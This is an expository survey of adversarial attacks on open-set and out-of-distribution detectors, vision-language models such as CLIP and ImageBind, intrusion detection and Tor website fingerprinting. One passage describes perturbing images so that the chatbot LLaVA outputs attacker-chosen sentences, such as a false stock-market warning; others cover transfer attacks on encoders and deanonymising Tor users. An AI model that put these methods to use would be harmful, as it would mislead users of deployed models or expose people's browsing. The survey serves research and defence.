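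Enevoldsen and colleagues attacked a maximum-logit detector on TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unseen ones. The network labelled 84.2% of known images correctly, averaged over five choices of known classes, and the detector had an AUROC of 0.83 before any attack. An informed attacker knows whether each image belongs to a known class, so it can raise the scores of only the unseen images (false familiarity) or lower those of only the known ones (false novelty). An uninformed attacker has to apply the same attack to every image.

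| Informed attack | AUROC, one step | AUROC, many steps |
|---|---|---|
| False familiarity | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| False novelty | 0.34 | 0.06 |

False-familiarity attacks, which make unseen images look familiar, were more effective at both strengths than false-novelty attacks, which make known images look new. False familiarity could push the typical unseen image above 99% of the original scores, while one-step false-novelty attacks couldn't push the typical known image into the bottom 1%. The attacks in the second row used more steps but also a larger perturbation budget (0.07 instead of 0.04), which may explain part of their improvement. Combining the two attacks almost perfectly reversed the ranking of known and unseen images.

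The order changed for uninformed attackers. Raising every image's familiarity score did surprisingly little harm, because the known images' scores also rose and mostly stayed higher than those of unseen images. Lowering every score did more damage, because the known images' scores fell further.

The informed case is probably more realistic. Someone who wants a mushroom accepted knows it's a mushroom and only has to guess that the class list leaves mushrooms out. The uninformed case applies to an attacker who alters a stream of pictures without looking at them. AUROC can mislead in this case, because if all the scores went up without changing order, AUROC would stay the same while a system with a fixed cutoff would accept nearly everything.

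Enevoldsen and colleagues tested whether a defender could detect unfamiliar images by measuring how much a one-step attack changed each image's maximum logit. This score had an AUROC of 0.81, slightly worse than the 0.83 of the maximum logit itself, and the two scores were so closely related that measuring the change seemed to add little.

### Attacks on the label and attacks on the score

The attack that cut AUROC from 81.2 to 51.5 in *Open-set Adversarial Defense* took a single step, and it also cut accuracy on the known classes from 96.0% to 31.8%. The CIFAR-10 network knew six of the ten classes and used OpenMax to reject the other four. (Another table in the paper puts the accuracy without an attack at 93.1%.)

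The paper proposes an Open-Set Defense Network, or OSDN, which learns from attacked images of the known classes. Some of its layers smooth out noise in the features. It is also trained to rebuild the clean image from the attacked one and to predict how many quarter turns the image has been rotated, so that it learns more about each object than its label requires. OSDN recovered to 88.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 79.1 under the one-step attack, and to 74.2% and 70.6 under a five-step attack. Most of the improvement came from adversarial training, which raised AUROC from 45.9 to 66.1 in a separate test of the components. The other components brought it to 69.6.

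All these attacks aimed to change the predicted label. On an unseen image, they pushed the network away from its original label, which may well make the image look less familiar and so help the detector. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, repeated the test with an attack that follows the gradient of the familiarity score. They trained OSDN on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and took unfamiliar images from eight other datasets. The table shows the effect of attacking the known images, with a budget of 8 out of 255.

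| What the attack aims at | Accuracy on known images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The label | 41.9% | 0.813 |
| The familiarity score | 77.7% | 0.544 |

OSDN's AUROC was 0.827 without an attack, and attacking the label hardly changed it. Attacking the score left most labels correct but nearly destroyed detection. When the attacker also altered the unfamiliar images, AUROC fell to 0.251. OSDN's earlier results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who wants to get past the detector.

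### Training the detector on attacked outside images

These results also help to explain why adversarial training on known classes doesn't protect a detector. The training rewards the network for keeping "cat" ahead of the other labels when someone attacks an image of a cat. If the attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 90% to 50%, the label stays the same but the familiarity score drops. The training also doesn't constrain the scores of unseen objects, because it never includes them. Such networks also detect unfamiliar inputs less well without an attack, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the networks' lower ordinary accuracy is a reason.

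One remedy is to attack outside images during training too. A method called ALOE minimises

loss(attacked known image, its label) + λ × loss(attacked outside image, equal probabilities)

The second term trains the network to give each of the K labels a probability of 1/K, however the attacker alters the outside image. It serves the same purpose as the background class in Sehwag and colleagues' training, but without adding an output. It has a similar weakness, because the network is trained only on the outside images that the designer chose.

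Azizmalayeri and colleagues try to cover a wider range of unfamiliar inputs by adding a generator, a second network that produces features meant to resemble those of familiar images. Their detector, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD), learns to distinguish real features from generated ones. The real features come from a network that has already been adversarially trained. ATD also trains on attacked known images and attacked photographs of food, but not on attacked versions of the generated features, because attacking those didn't help.

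They then compared the methods under attacks on the known images, the unfamiliar images, or both. All figures are AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the known data.

| Detector | No attack | Known images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Adversarial training on known classes, OpenMax | 0.805 | 0.468 | 0.508 | 0.208 |
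| An improved version of that training, OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| ALOE, OpenMax | 0.868 | 0.584 | 0.606 | 0.261 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The detector that performed best without an attack performed worst when the attacker altered both familiar and unfamiliar images. ALOE did better than basic adversarial training but worse than improved adversarial training, which used no outside images. Training on attacked outside images therefore doesn't guarantee a robust detector, and the choice of images matters. ALOE's original test used an attack budget of only 1/255.

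ATD clearly performed best, although it faced 100 attack steps and the others faced only ten. Its result depended heavily on the robust features. With features from an ordinary network, its AUROC was 0.029 when both kinds of image were attacked.

ATD's lead also depended on the test images, which included MNIST digits. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* later tested ATD with unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 only. Its score fell from 0.820 to 0.371 under a 1,000-step attack on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

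### Newer detectors

The same paper proposes a detector called AROS and reports much better results for it. AROS takes an adversarially trained classifier and removes its last layer to get features. It then fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each known class and draws very unlikely points from it to stand in for unseen objects, so it requires no outside images.

AROS then treats an image's features as the starting state z of a process that changes over time, following

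dz/dt = h(z)

where h is a trained network layer. Training encourages known and invented features to settle at separate resting points. Near a stable resting point, a small disturbance dies away, as when a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom. The last layer helps to keep the resting points for the two groups apart. If an attack changes the features only slightly, the process should carry them back to where they would have ended up anyway.

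With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the paper reports these AUROCs at a budget of 8 out of 255:

| Detector | No attack | PGD, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATD | 0.820 | 0.371 | 0.362 | 0.348 |
| RODEO, which trains on outside data | 0.756 | 0.378 | 0.359 | 0.323 |
| AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.789 | 0.764 |

The attacks targeted each detector's own score, which avoided the flaw in the OSDN tests. AROS also did fairly well on larger images. With ImageNet as the known data, attacks with a budget of 4/255 lowered its AUROC from 0.846 to 0.753 on iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals.

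AROS still had an AUROC of 0.567 under attack when its features came from an undefended network, whereas ATD's fell almost to zero without robust features. The AROS result gives reason for caution because an undefended network's features should be easy to manipulate, since Rozsa and colleagues moved such a network's logits towards almost any class with barely visible changes. The stabilising layer receives only the features, so if an attacker can give a mushroom the features of a frog, nothing later in the system can tell them apart. The layer may have made it hard for the attack to find such changes. A direct attack on the features would help to settle this, and Tramèr's reduction is another reason to check unusually large gains in robustness.

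Li, Chang and Chen (2025) report even higher numbers in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. Their detector, SaGD, measures how far an image's features lie from those of nearby training images. It learns from attacked versions of known images, using a training method that favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and six other datasets as unfamiliar data, its AUROC was 0.958 without an attack and 0.930 under AutoAttack.

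These figures aren't comparable with those for AROS. The test images differ, and most of the attacks came from a standard toolbox, with no indication that anyone adapted them to target the familiarity score. The results suggest that the attacks didn't target this score effectively and were therefore a weak test of the detector. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, four of the five main attacks slightly raised SaGD's AUROC, from 0.873 without an attack to as much as 0.882.

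The newest of these detectors is ROSS, the one by Stoica and colleagues that scores many noisy copies of each image. It uses the median score and the spread of the scores around it, because unfamiliar images tend to have less stable scores. The final score is

min(S₉₅, median) + max(0, median − S₉₅) × (1 + λ/spread)

where S₉₅ is a value that 95% of known images exceed, and λ sets the size of the bonus for stability. Only images that already look familiar get the bonus, because some very unfamiliar images have scores that are low but steady. Without an attack, the median alone had an average AUROC of about 0.84 on CIFAR-10, and the spread alone had about 0.70.

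An attacker can also use the formula to search for a nearby image whose noisy copies all score high. ROSS improved on earlier detectors by up to 40 points of AUROC, but it still missed 82% of attacked images at a budget of 8. Even after a large gain in AUROC, a detector can be far from usable at any particular cutoff.

An adaptive attack can lower a detector's score further than a standard attack does. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) gives an example from a related task, spotting faulty products after seeing only a few normal ones. On the MVTec-AD collection, it reports an AUROC of 0.977 without an attack and 0.762 under standard PGD. An adaptive attack that followed every step of the defence and averaged over its random shifts of the image lowered this to 0.671. On another collection, the standard attack was slightly stronger, with an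 AUROC of 0.618 against 0.625 for the adaptive attack, so it makes sense to run both.

### Guarantees around an unfamiliar input

These tests all depend on the attacks someone tried. Certified detection instead proves an upper limit on how familiar an input can look after any change within the attacker's budget. If that limit is below the cutoff, no attack within the budget can get the input accepted.

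For a linear classifier, the limit is easy to calculate. An attacker who can change each number by at most ε can raise class k's score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of that class's weights. In the three-class example, with ε = 0.2, the attacker can raise the scores of the unseen object at (0.1, 0, 5) to at most 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. All three are below the cutoff of 0.5, so the detector is certain to reject the object.

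For a deep network, one can compute such ranges layer by layer. The ranges soon become too wide, because the calculation assumes that each number can take its worst value independently of the others. For example, if a number can vary by ε in either direction, subtracting it from itself always gives zero, but range arithmetic gives anything from −2ε to 2ε. Designers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this restricts what else it can learn.

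Randomised smoothing limits how much a small change to an input can affect its score, without tracking that change through the network's layers. The detector adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes the median of their scores. If an attacker changes the input slightly, the distributions of noisy copies before and after the change overlap. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and ε the Euclidean length of the change. If ε equals σ and at least 84% of the original input's noisy copies score below the cutoff, at least half of the altered input's noisy copies must too. If ε is twice σ, the required share is 97.7%.

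This works with almost any familiarity score, but noise makes images harder to recognise. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) adds a diffusion model that removes the noise before the detector sees the image. The approach needs many runs of the network for each input, and its guarantees work best for changes of small Euclidean length. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, the guarantee would cover this change only if all but about two in a trillion noisy copies scored below the cutoff, which nobody can check by sampling.

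As with certified classifiers, proving that 1,000 photographs of mushrooms will stay rejected guarantees nothing about the next mushroom, or about seashells. A certificate also can't help with an object that looks familiar before anyone alters it, such as the one at (2, 1, 3), because there is no rejection to certify.

### What known examples can't teach a detector

Even without an attacker, known examples may not contain enough information to train the best detector. Suppose every input is a single number and known inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Unseen inputs could be spread evenly either from 8 to 12 or from −2 to 2. The known training data would look the same in both cases, no matter how much the designer collects.

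In the first world, a detector that accepts everything from 0 to 10 misses half of the unseen inputs, an average error of 25% across the two groups. If it rejects everything above 8, it wrongly rejects 20% of the known inputs but misses no unseen ones, and the average error falls to 10%. In the second world, the detector has to reject everything below 2 to do equally well. No single rule achieves 10% in both worlds, and rejecting everything below 2 and above 8 gives 20% in each. To do better, the designer needs some information about the unseen inputs. Outside images can provide it only if they come from the same side as the unseen inputs.

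The problem disappears if known and unseen inputs never overlap and the detector can learn the exact range of the known ones. If that range is 0 to 10, the detector can accept everything in it and reject the rest without knowing which world it is in. An attacker can bring the problem back. Suppose unseen inputs begin at 10.5 and the attacker can move any input by up to 1. The attacker can then move a known input at 10 and an unseen input at 10.5 to the same point, such as 10.2, where no detector can tell them apart. To prevent this, the gap between known and unseen inputs must be more than twice the attacker's budget.

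## Models whose class list is written at test time

An image-text model can use a new label, such as "mushroom", as soon as someone types it, whereas an ordinary CIFAR-10 network would have to be retrained. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known model of this kind. Its two networks, an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, turn pictures and text into vectors of the same length. Training on 400 million captioned pictures moved each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

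To classify pictures, the operator writes a list of label texts, such as "a photo of a mushroom". The model returns the label with the highest score:

score of label k = cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

Here tₖ is the text of label k, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

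Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder in effect produces the weights of a linear classifier, one vector per label. In the earlier three-class example, the unseen object at (0.1, 0, 5) got the label "class 1" because no score depended on its third coordinate. If the operator adds a label with weights (0, 0, 1), the object scores 5 on that label and gets the right label without retraining.

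### The model still has to choose from the list

If the operator's list doesn't include "mushroom", some other label will still have the highest score for a picture of a mushroom. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) argues that vision-language models are therefore not open-set by default, however much they saw in training. The closed-world assumption still applies, but to the classes on the operator's list instead of the training labels.

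They tested six image-text classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They ran each picture twice, once with all 1,000 labels and once without its correct label, so every answer in the second round was wrong. By their figures, a cutoff on CLIP's softmax probability that keeps 95% of its correct answers also accepts about 34,000 of the 50,000 wrong ones. A cutoff strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers correct keeps only 3.4% of CLIP's correct answers, and 11.1% for the best of the six models. The test is hard because ImageNet contains many similar classes, so a picture of a spaniel whose breed is missing from the labels will closely match the name of another spaniel breed.

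For CLIP, a low similarity to every label was a worse warning sign than a low softmax probability, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.80.

Trying to list every object can make a model worse. When Miller and colleagues added more and more nouns to the list, both accuracy and the detection of unlisted objects declined. Adding meaningless strings such as "braxl", which act as a none-of-the-above class, worked better. Without these strings, ImageBind, a model that also handles sound, gave a listed label to all 50,000 pictures whose correct label was missing. With 2,500 random strings, it did so for only 22,872, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. CLIP improved less, with 35,092 such errors remaining.

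### When the attacker knows the list

The length of φ(x) scales every score by the same factor, so the ranking of the labels depends only on the products φ(x) · uₖ, where uₖ is label k's text vector scaled to length 1. The model is therefore a linear classifier in the shared space, and the attacker again has at most K − 1 independent class-difference directions, uₖ − u_y.

In a shared space of 512 dimensions, a common size, a list of ten labels leaves at least 503 dimensions that can't affect the ranking. A list of 1,000 labels may leave none, because the differences between the label embeddings can span the whole space. These counts don't carry over to the pixels an attacker changes, because the image encoder that maps pixels into the shared space is far from linear.

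Each new label also gives the attacker a new target. In the three-class example, the model assigns the label with weights (0, 0, 1) to the unseen object, but an attacker can now make it assign that label to the member of class 1 at (2, 1, 0) with a change of just over 1.41.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used differences between text vectors to attack ordinary classifiers without any access to them. They searched for a single pattern that, when added to public images, moves CLIP's image vector in the direction from the original label's text vector to the target label's. The search also penalised movement towards the other labels on the victim's list. With changes of up to 32/255 per pixel, which people can often see, the pattern made CIFAR-10 networks classify an average of 96.5% of images as "ship". At 16/255, the average was 71.1%. Against adversarially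 trained networks, the success rate was only 15% to 30% at the larger budget.

When the attacker didn't know the other labels, the success rate against an ImageNet ResNet fell from 77.6% to 20.4%. The attacker didn't need the exact list, however. Having only reworded labels, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", lowered the success rate by at most about five percentage points, and adding 1,000 irrelevant labels made almost no difference. A reworded label presumably has a similar text vector, and a padded list still contains the real labels. The attacker still needs a rough idea of the competing classes, and these tests didn't cover an attacker who guesses them wrongly.

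### Aiming at a point instead of a class

If an attacker doesn't know the class list, or the operator may rewrite it after the attack, the attacker can aim the image's vector at the target's text vector. If the two point in exactly the same direction, their cosine is 1, and no other text can match that score unless its vector also has that direction. Barring such a tie, the target wins on every list that includes it, even if the operator adds random strings like "braxl".

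An approximate match also gives a guarantee. If the angle between the embeddings of the image and the target text is θ, the model ranks the target above every label more than 2θ away from it. At a cosine of 0.96, θ is about 16°, so only labels within about 33° of the target, such as near-synonyms, could still rank higher.

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) showed that attackers can get this close. They paired each of 100 ImageNet images with a random label, then altered each image to raise the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the label's text. The table shows the results on ImageBind.

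| Pictures | Largest change per pixel | Average cosine with the text | Share that get this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with their own labels | – | 0.29 | 67% |
| Unaltered, with random labels | – | 0.09 | 0% |
| Altered towards random labels | 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% |
| Altered towards random labels | 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% |

Even the smallest change brought the pictures about twice as close to the false label as real pictures are to their true ones. A defender could treat such a close match as suspicious, but an attacker who knows the list can stop much sooner. Zhang and colleagues used only queries to the model, stopped as soon as the label changed, and succeeded on 98% of pictures. The average cosine was 0.26, which is normal for a genuine match.

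Altering the vectors this slightly was enough to change a label but not to control other systems that use the same vectors. An image generator working from them almost never produced the target. With more queries, the cosine rose to 0.37 and the generator produced the target 38% of the time. With full access to the model and a budget of 16/255, it produced the target 64% of the time. When it worked from unaltered pictures, it produced the correct object 42% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to know which system will use the vector, and that system doesn't need to have a class list.

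The same approach worked on sound. Zhang and colleagues altered recordings so that ImageBind gave all of them the chosen text label, even though it had never trained on sounds paired with text, only on pairs that each included an image.

When the system writes free text, the target can be any sentence. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP's image encoder. They chose six sentences, including a false stock-market warning, and tried each on 25 pictures. LLaVA produced the chosen sentence every time when they could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 of its range, which is too little to see.

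### Attacks on encoders the attacker can't see

Two encoders can place the same text at different points, so an image aimed at that text's point in one encoder's space may miss it in another's. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, images made with one version of OpenCLIP, an open copy of CLIP, always fooled ImageBind, which builds on a similar encoder, but fooled AudioCLIP only 1% of the time. Images made with two versions fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 90%. The AudioCLIP result is for a partly trained version, and the attack didn't carry over to the finished one. Against Titan, a commercial model from Amazon, combining this method with queries worked on 42% of images and cost about a dollar per image.

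*SGHA-Attack* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to matching only the final vector, which can overfit the attack to one encoder, so it also matches the encoder's intermediate layers.

An attacker who only wants to cause errors doesn't need a target text. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed a single pattern that pushes every image's vector away from its starting point, much as the Opposite-Direction Feature Attack does in person search. They used a pool of 64 CLIP encoders, choosing at each step the ones the pattern had fooled least. With changes of up to 12/255, the pattern removed 75.6% of the accuracy of nine other encoders, averaged over eight datasets, compared with 51.6% for the best earlier pattern. The effect on chatbots varied more, with losses of 29% to 64% of their scores for captioning photographs.

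Retrieval systems, which find text for a picture or a picture for text, have no class list to attack. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), inputs altered using one of four models fooled the other three 47% to 71% of the time, depending on the source model. The best earlier methods succeeded 5 to 8 percentage points less often.

Cleaning the image before it reaches the model can be a much weaker defence when the attacker accounts for the cleaning. JPEG compression cut the success of Zhang and colleagues' attack on ImageBind from 100% to 5%, but success rose back to 88% when they included an approximation of JPEG in the attack. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) rebuild the image several times with a generative model and combine the results, which brings attack success on ImageBind close to zero. The JPEG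 result is a reason to also test this defence against attacks computed through the generative model.

### Robustness that has to survive a new list

Adversarial training can protect an image-text model, but the operator may later use labels nobody anticipated during training. In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao and colleagues (2022) tuned CLIP on attacked images so that each image stayed closest to the text of its correct label. This raised robustness by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 datasets not used in the tuning.

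This method, called TeCoA, compares each image only with the labels of the tuning set. Schlarmann and colleagues argue that it can badly distort the image vectors with respect to all other texts. Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels or texts. It minimises

the largest ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² over all z within the budget of x

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the tuned one. An attacked image should get the same vector that the original CLIP gave the clean image.

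The paper proves that if two image vectors are a distance D apart, their cosines with any text differ by at most 2D divided by the length of the longer vector. So if the correct label originally leads by more than twice this bound, it stays ahead whatever else is on the list. In practice, D is small only for images that resemble the tuning images, so this isn't a guarantee for new images.

Schlarmann and colleagues tuned both methods on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 and tested them on 13 other datasets.

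| Encoder | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | Other datasets, no attack | Other datasets, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

TeCoA is more robust than FARE on the labels it trained with, but not on other lists. FARE's small lead under attack on those lists comes from one two-class dataset of tissue images, on which it scores about 50% with or without an attack, no better than guessing. Without that dataset, both methods score about 31% under attack. FARE does, however, lose much less accuracy on unaltered images. It also stopped all the attacks meant to make LLaVA produce a sentence chosen by the attacker, at budgets up to 4/255.

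FARE's accuracy under attack varied widely around the average. It was 74.4% on STL-10, whose ten classes are common animals and vehicles that ImageNet also covers, but only 12.7% on car models and 2.6% on aircraft models. A dataset that wasn't used for tuning can still share classes with the tuning data, and the protection carried over least to fine distinctions that ImageNet doesn't cover.

Newer methods improve modestly on these results. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a mean gain of 6.4% over FARE against attacks with a small budget of 1/255. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports gains of 1.2% at 2/255 and 1.4% at 4/255 after tuning only on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

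The tuning conditions may matter more than the method. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), models tuned on the much smaller TinyImageNet averaged 2.3% to 8.7% on 15 other datasets at 4/255. TeCoA had the lowest average, 2.3%, but scored 31.9% in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests.

Zero-shot tests like these always include the correct label in the class list. They measure whether a model still labels an attacked image of a mushroom "mushroom", but not what it does with the image when that label is missing from the list.

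### Attackers with a fixed list of targets

Attackers can make a closed-world assumption too. Some train a generator, a network that takes an image and a target class and produces the adversarial change in one step, instead of searching for a new change for each image. A generator trained on 200 target classes may not work for any other class.

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) tested this in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* by training generators on 200 ImageNet classes and choosing targets outside those classes. Their own generator, CD-MTA, takes a picture of the target instead of a class label. It learns to make the altered image resemble that picture in a classifier's middle layers, where features depend less on the class list than the final scores do. The table shows attack success against other networks, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a ResNet-50 used to guide the training.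 The last three columns are for networks trained on other datasets.

| Generator | How the attacker specifies the target | 800 other ImageNet classes | 200 bird species | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | Class label | 0.14% | – | – | – |
| CGNC | CLIP's vector for the class name | 1.66% | 0.54% | 9.86% | 9.87% |
| GAKer | A picture | 23.05% | 1.14% | 3.60% | 2.00% |
| CD-MTA | A picture | 56.90% | 9.07% | 11.76% | 19.26% |

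These figures average over all possible targets. An attack that ignored the requested target and turned every image into the same class would score 10% with ten classes and 0.5% with 200. CGNC's results on the other datasets are therefore what one would expect from an attack that ignores its target, even though CLIP can represent any class name. CD-MTA scores far above that level on birds and about twice as high on house numbers, but barely higher on CIFAR-10.

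The older generators, CGNC and GAKer, also tended to push predictions toward the classes they were trained to target. When Gonçalves and colleagues gave them unseen targets, about 30% of the resulting errors fell into the 200 training classes, compared with about 20% for random noise. CD-MTA's share was close to that of noise.

The 56.90% figure overstates how well CD-MTA handles new classes. The ResNet-50 that guided its training had already learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the 800 targets that were new to the generator. Results on other datasets, which avoid this problem, are much lower. Against a network adversarially trained to resist small changes to every pixel, CD-MTA reached the 800 ImageNet targets only 0.30% of the time.

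## Network security, where either side may run the classifier

In most of the attacks described so far, the defender runs a classifier and the attacker tries to fool it. In network security, either side may run the classifier. A company may use one to spot intruders in its traffic, and an eavesdropper may use one to guess which websites a person visits. Errors on unseen classes hurt whoever runs the classifier, so a test without unseen classes makes intruders look weaker than they are and eavesdroppers look stronger.

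### Detecting intruders

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic and alerts security staff to possible attacks. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) describes two approaches. Misuse detection compares traffic with known attacks. The program Snort, for example, can flag any web request that contains "etc/passwd", the name of a file that lists a Linux server's user accounts. A trained misuse detector can also catch variants of known attacks if they are similar enough to its training examples. Anomaly detection learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever deviates from it.

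An intruder can evade misuse detection by using a new kind of attack. If the system classifies the attack as ordinary traffic, that is a case of false familiarity, and the intruder may not have had to perturb anything.

Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued in *Outside the Closed World* that intrusion detection is a poor fit for machine learning, which is better at finding things similar to the examples it was trained on. Spam filters work well partly because their designers have plenty of examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An intrusion detector is supposed to find attacks nobody has seen before, so there are no examples of them to train it on.

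Anomaly detection also makes a closed-world assumption. It needs no examples of attacks, but it does need a complete picture of harmless traffic. If an office installs a new backup program, the detector may flag its traffic simply because it is new. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that normal traffic varies enormously, and that errors do more harm in network security than in most other uses of machine learning. A wrong book recommendation does a shop little harm, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. The analyst also has to work out whether the unusual traffic is an attack.

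Rimmer and colleagues write that detection systems still regularly raise false alarms and sometimes miss intrusions. Encryption has also made traffic contents harder to inspect, so many systems work from summaries such as packet counts and arrival times.

The defender does have one advantage, because a new method of attack may serve a familiar purpose. Someone stealing trade secrets may get in through an unknown flaw and infect only a few machines, but eventually has to send the data out. Rimmer and colleagues note that this step may be clearly visible in outgoing traffic. A defender can look for it there without knowing how the intruder got in.

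### Guessing which site someone visits

The Tor network hides which websites its users visit by sending their traffic through three relays, usually run by volunteers. The first, called the guard, has the user's address, and the last, called the exit, has the destination, but no single relay has both. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic but not its volume, direction or timing.

Website fingerprinting exploits those patterns. An observer, such as the user's internet provider or whoever runs the guard, visits a list of pages through Tor and records the traffic each one produces. The observer then trains a classifier on these recordings and applies it to the user's traffic. The known classes are the pages on the observer's list.

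A closed-world test assumes that the user visits only pages the classifier was trained on, so the classifier just has to tell those pages apart. In *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014) call this a very strong assumption, because any such list of pages is tiny compared with the web. For *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) ran eight exit relays over 13 weeks in 2023 and recorded a random sample of 13.9 million connections, which went to 1,142,115 different domains. An observer could hardly train a classifier on all of these domains, about 80% of which appeared only once.

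Juarez and colleagues also trained a forced-choice classifier on the 100 most popular sites and tested it on addresses from three people's browsing logs. Between 86% and 99% of its answers were wrong. They blame this partly on the lack of an "unknown" answer, but that can't be the only cause, because the classifier was right at most 16% of the time even for sites that appeared in the popularity ranking. They suggest that inner pages, such as search results, contributed, since their traffic can differ from that of a site's homepage.

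### How many alarms are right

An observer who gives the classifier an "unlisted" answer still faces a problem of proportion. Let t be the share of listed visits that set off an alarm, f the share of unlisted visits that do, and p the share of all visits that go to listed pages, known as the base rate. The share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

precision = t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

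Suppose the true positive rate t is 95%, the false positive rate f is 1%, and one visit in 1,000 goes to a listed page. Of 100,000 visits, 100 are to listed pages, and 95 of them set off an alarm. The other 99,900 visits set off 999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 8.7%, are correct.

In a closed world p is 1, so no alarm can come from an unlisted page. The observer may still confuse one listed page with another.

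Catching every listed visit would raise precision only to 9.1%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 16%. This fits Wang's argument in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) that earlier attacks failed in large open worlds because their designers had tried to catch as many listed visits as possible, which lowered precision.

Juarez and colleagues measured the effect with four listed pages, the homepages of Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter, and nearly 35,000 unlisted ones. The classifier was more than 90% accurate. It caught 80% of listed visits and raised false alarms on about 2.6% of the others. Precision depended almost entirely on how often people visit the listed pages:

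| Assumption about visits | Base rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| All 30,000 pages in the world are equally popular | 0.013% | 0.4% |
| The four listed pages are less popular ones | 0.5% | 13% |
| The four listed pages are the popular homepages | 3.5% | 53% |

For the middle row, the paper prints 0.13%, but its formula gives 13%. The last two base rates come from 80 people paid to do office tasks, so Tor users' base rates may differ. Juarez and colleagues expect a government to be more interested in something like a whistle-blower's blog post, which would have a lower base rate than any popular page.

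They then let the classifier reject low-probability answers, much as the threshold detectors for images do. This removed more than 63% of the false alarms. Even if it had removed no correct alarms, precision in the first row would have risen only to about 1.1%.

An observer can do better by raising the base rate, for example by watching a particular suspect. If one in ten of the suspect's visits goes to a listed page, 91% of the classifier's alarms in the worked example are correct. An observer could also discard alarms for sites that nobody on Tor was visiting at the time. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) mentions earlier work on ways to find out whether anyone on Tor visited a site at a given time.

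False alarms hurt the observer, and if a government acts on them without checking, they also hurt people who never visited the page.

The same formula applies to an intrusion detector. If a company has a million connections a day and 1,000 of them are attacks, a detector with the same error rates raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Analysts have to sort through them all, and these figures leave out any new attacks the detector can't recognise.

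### Tests on real Tor traffic

Cherubin and colleagues were the first to evaluate fingerprinting on real Tor traffic. Their observer runs an exit relay, where it can use the domain of each site to label real visits for training. For safety, they also did most of the testing at the exit, where users are anonymous. In one week of July 2020, they observed 3.9 million visits to 671,149 sites.

Accuracy was above 95% when the observer monitored five popular sites, but below 80% for 25 sites and below 60% for 100. Accuracy also counts correct "unlisted" answers, so it can look high for a short list even when the observer learns little.

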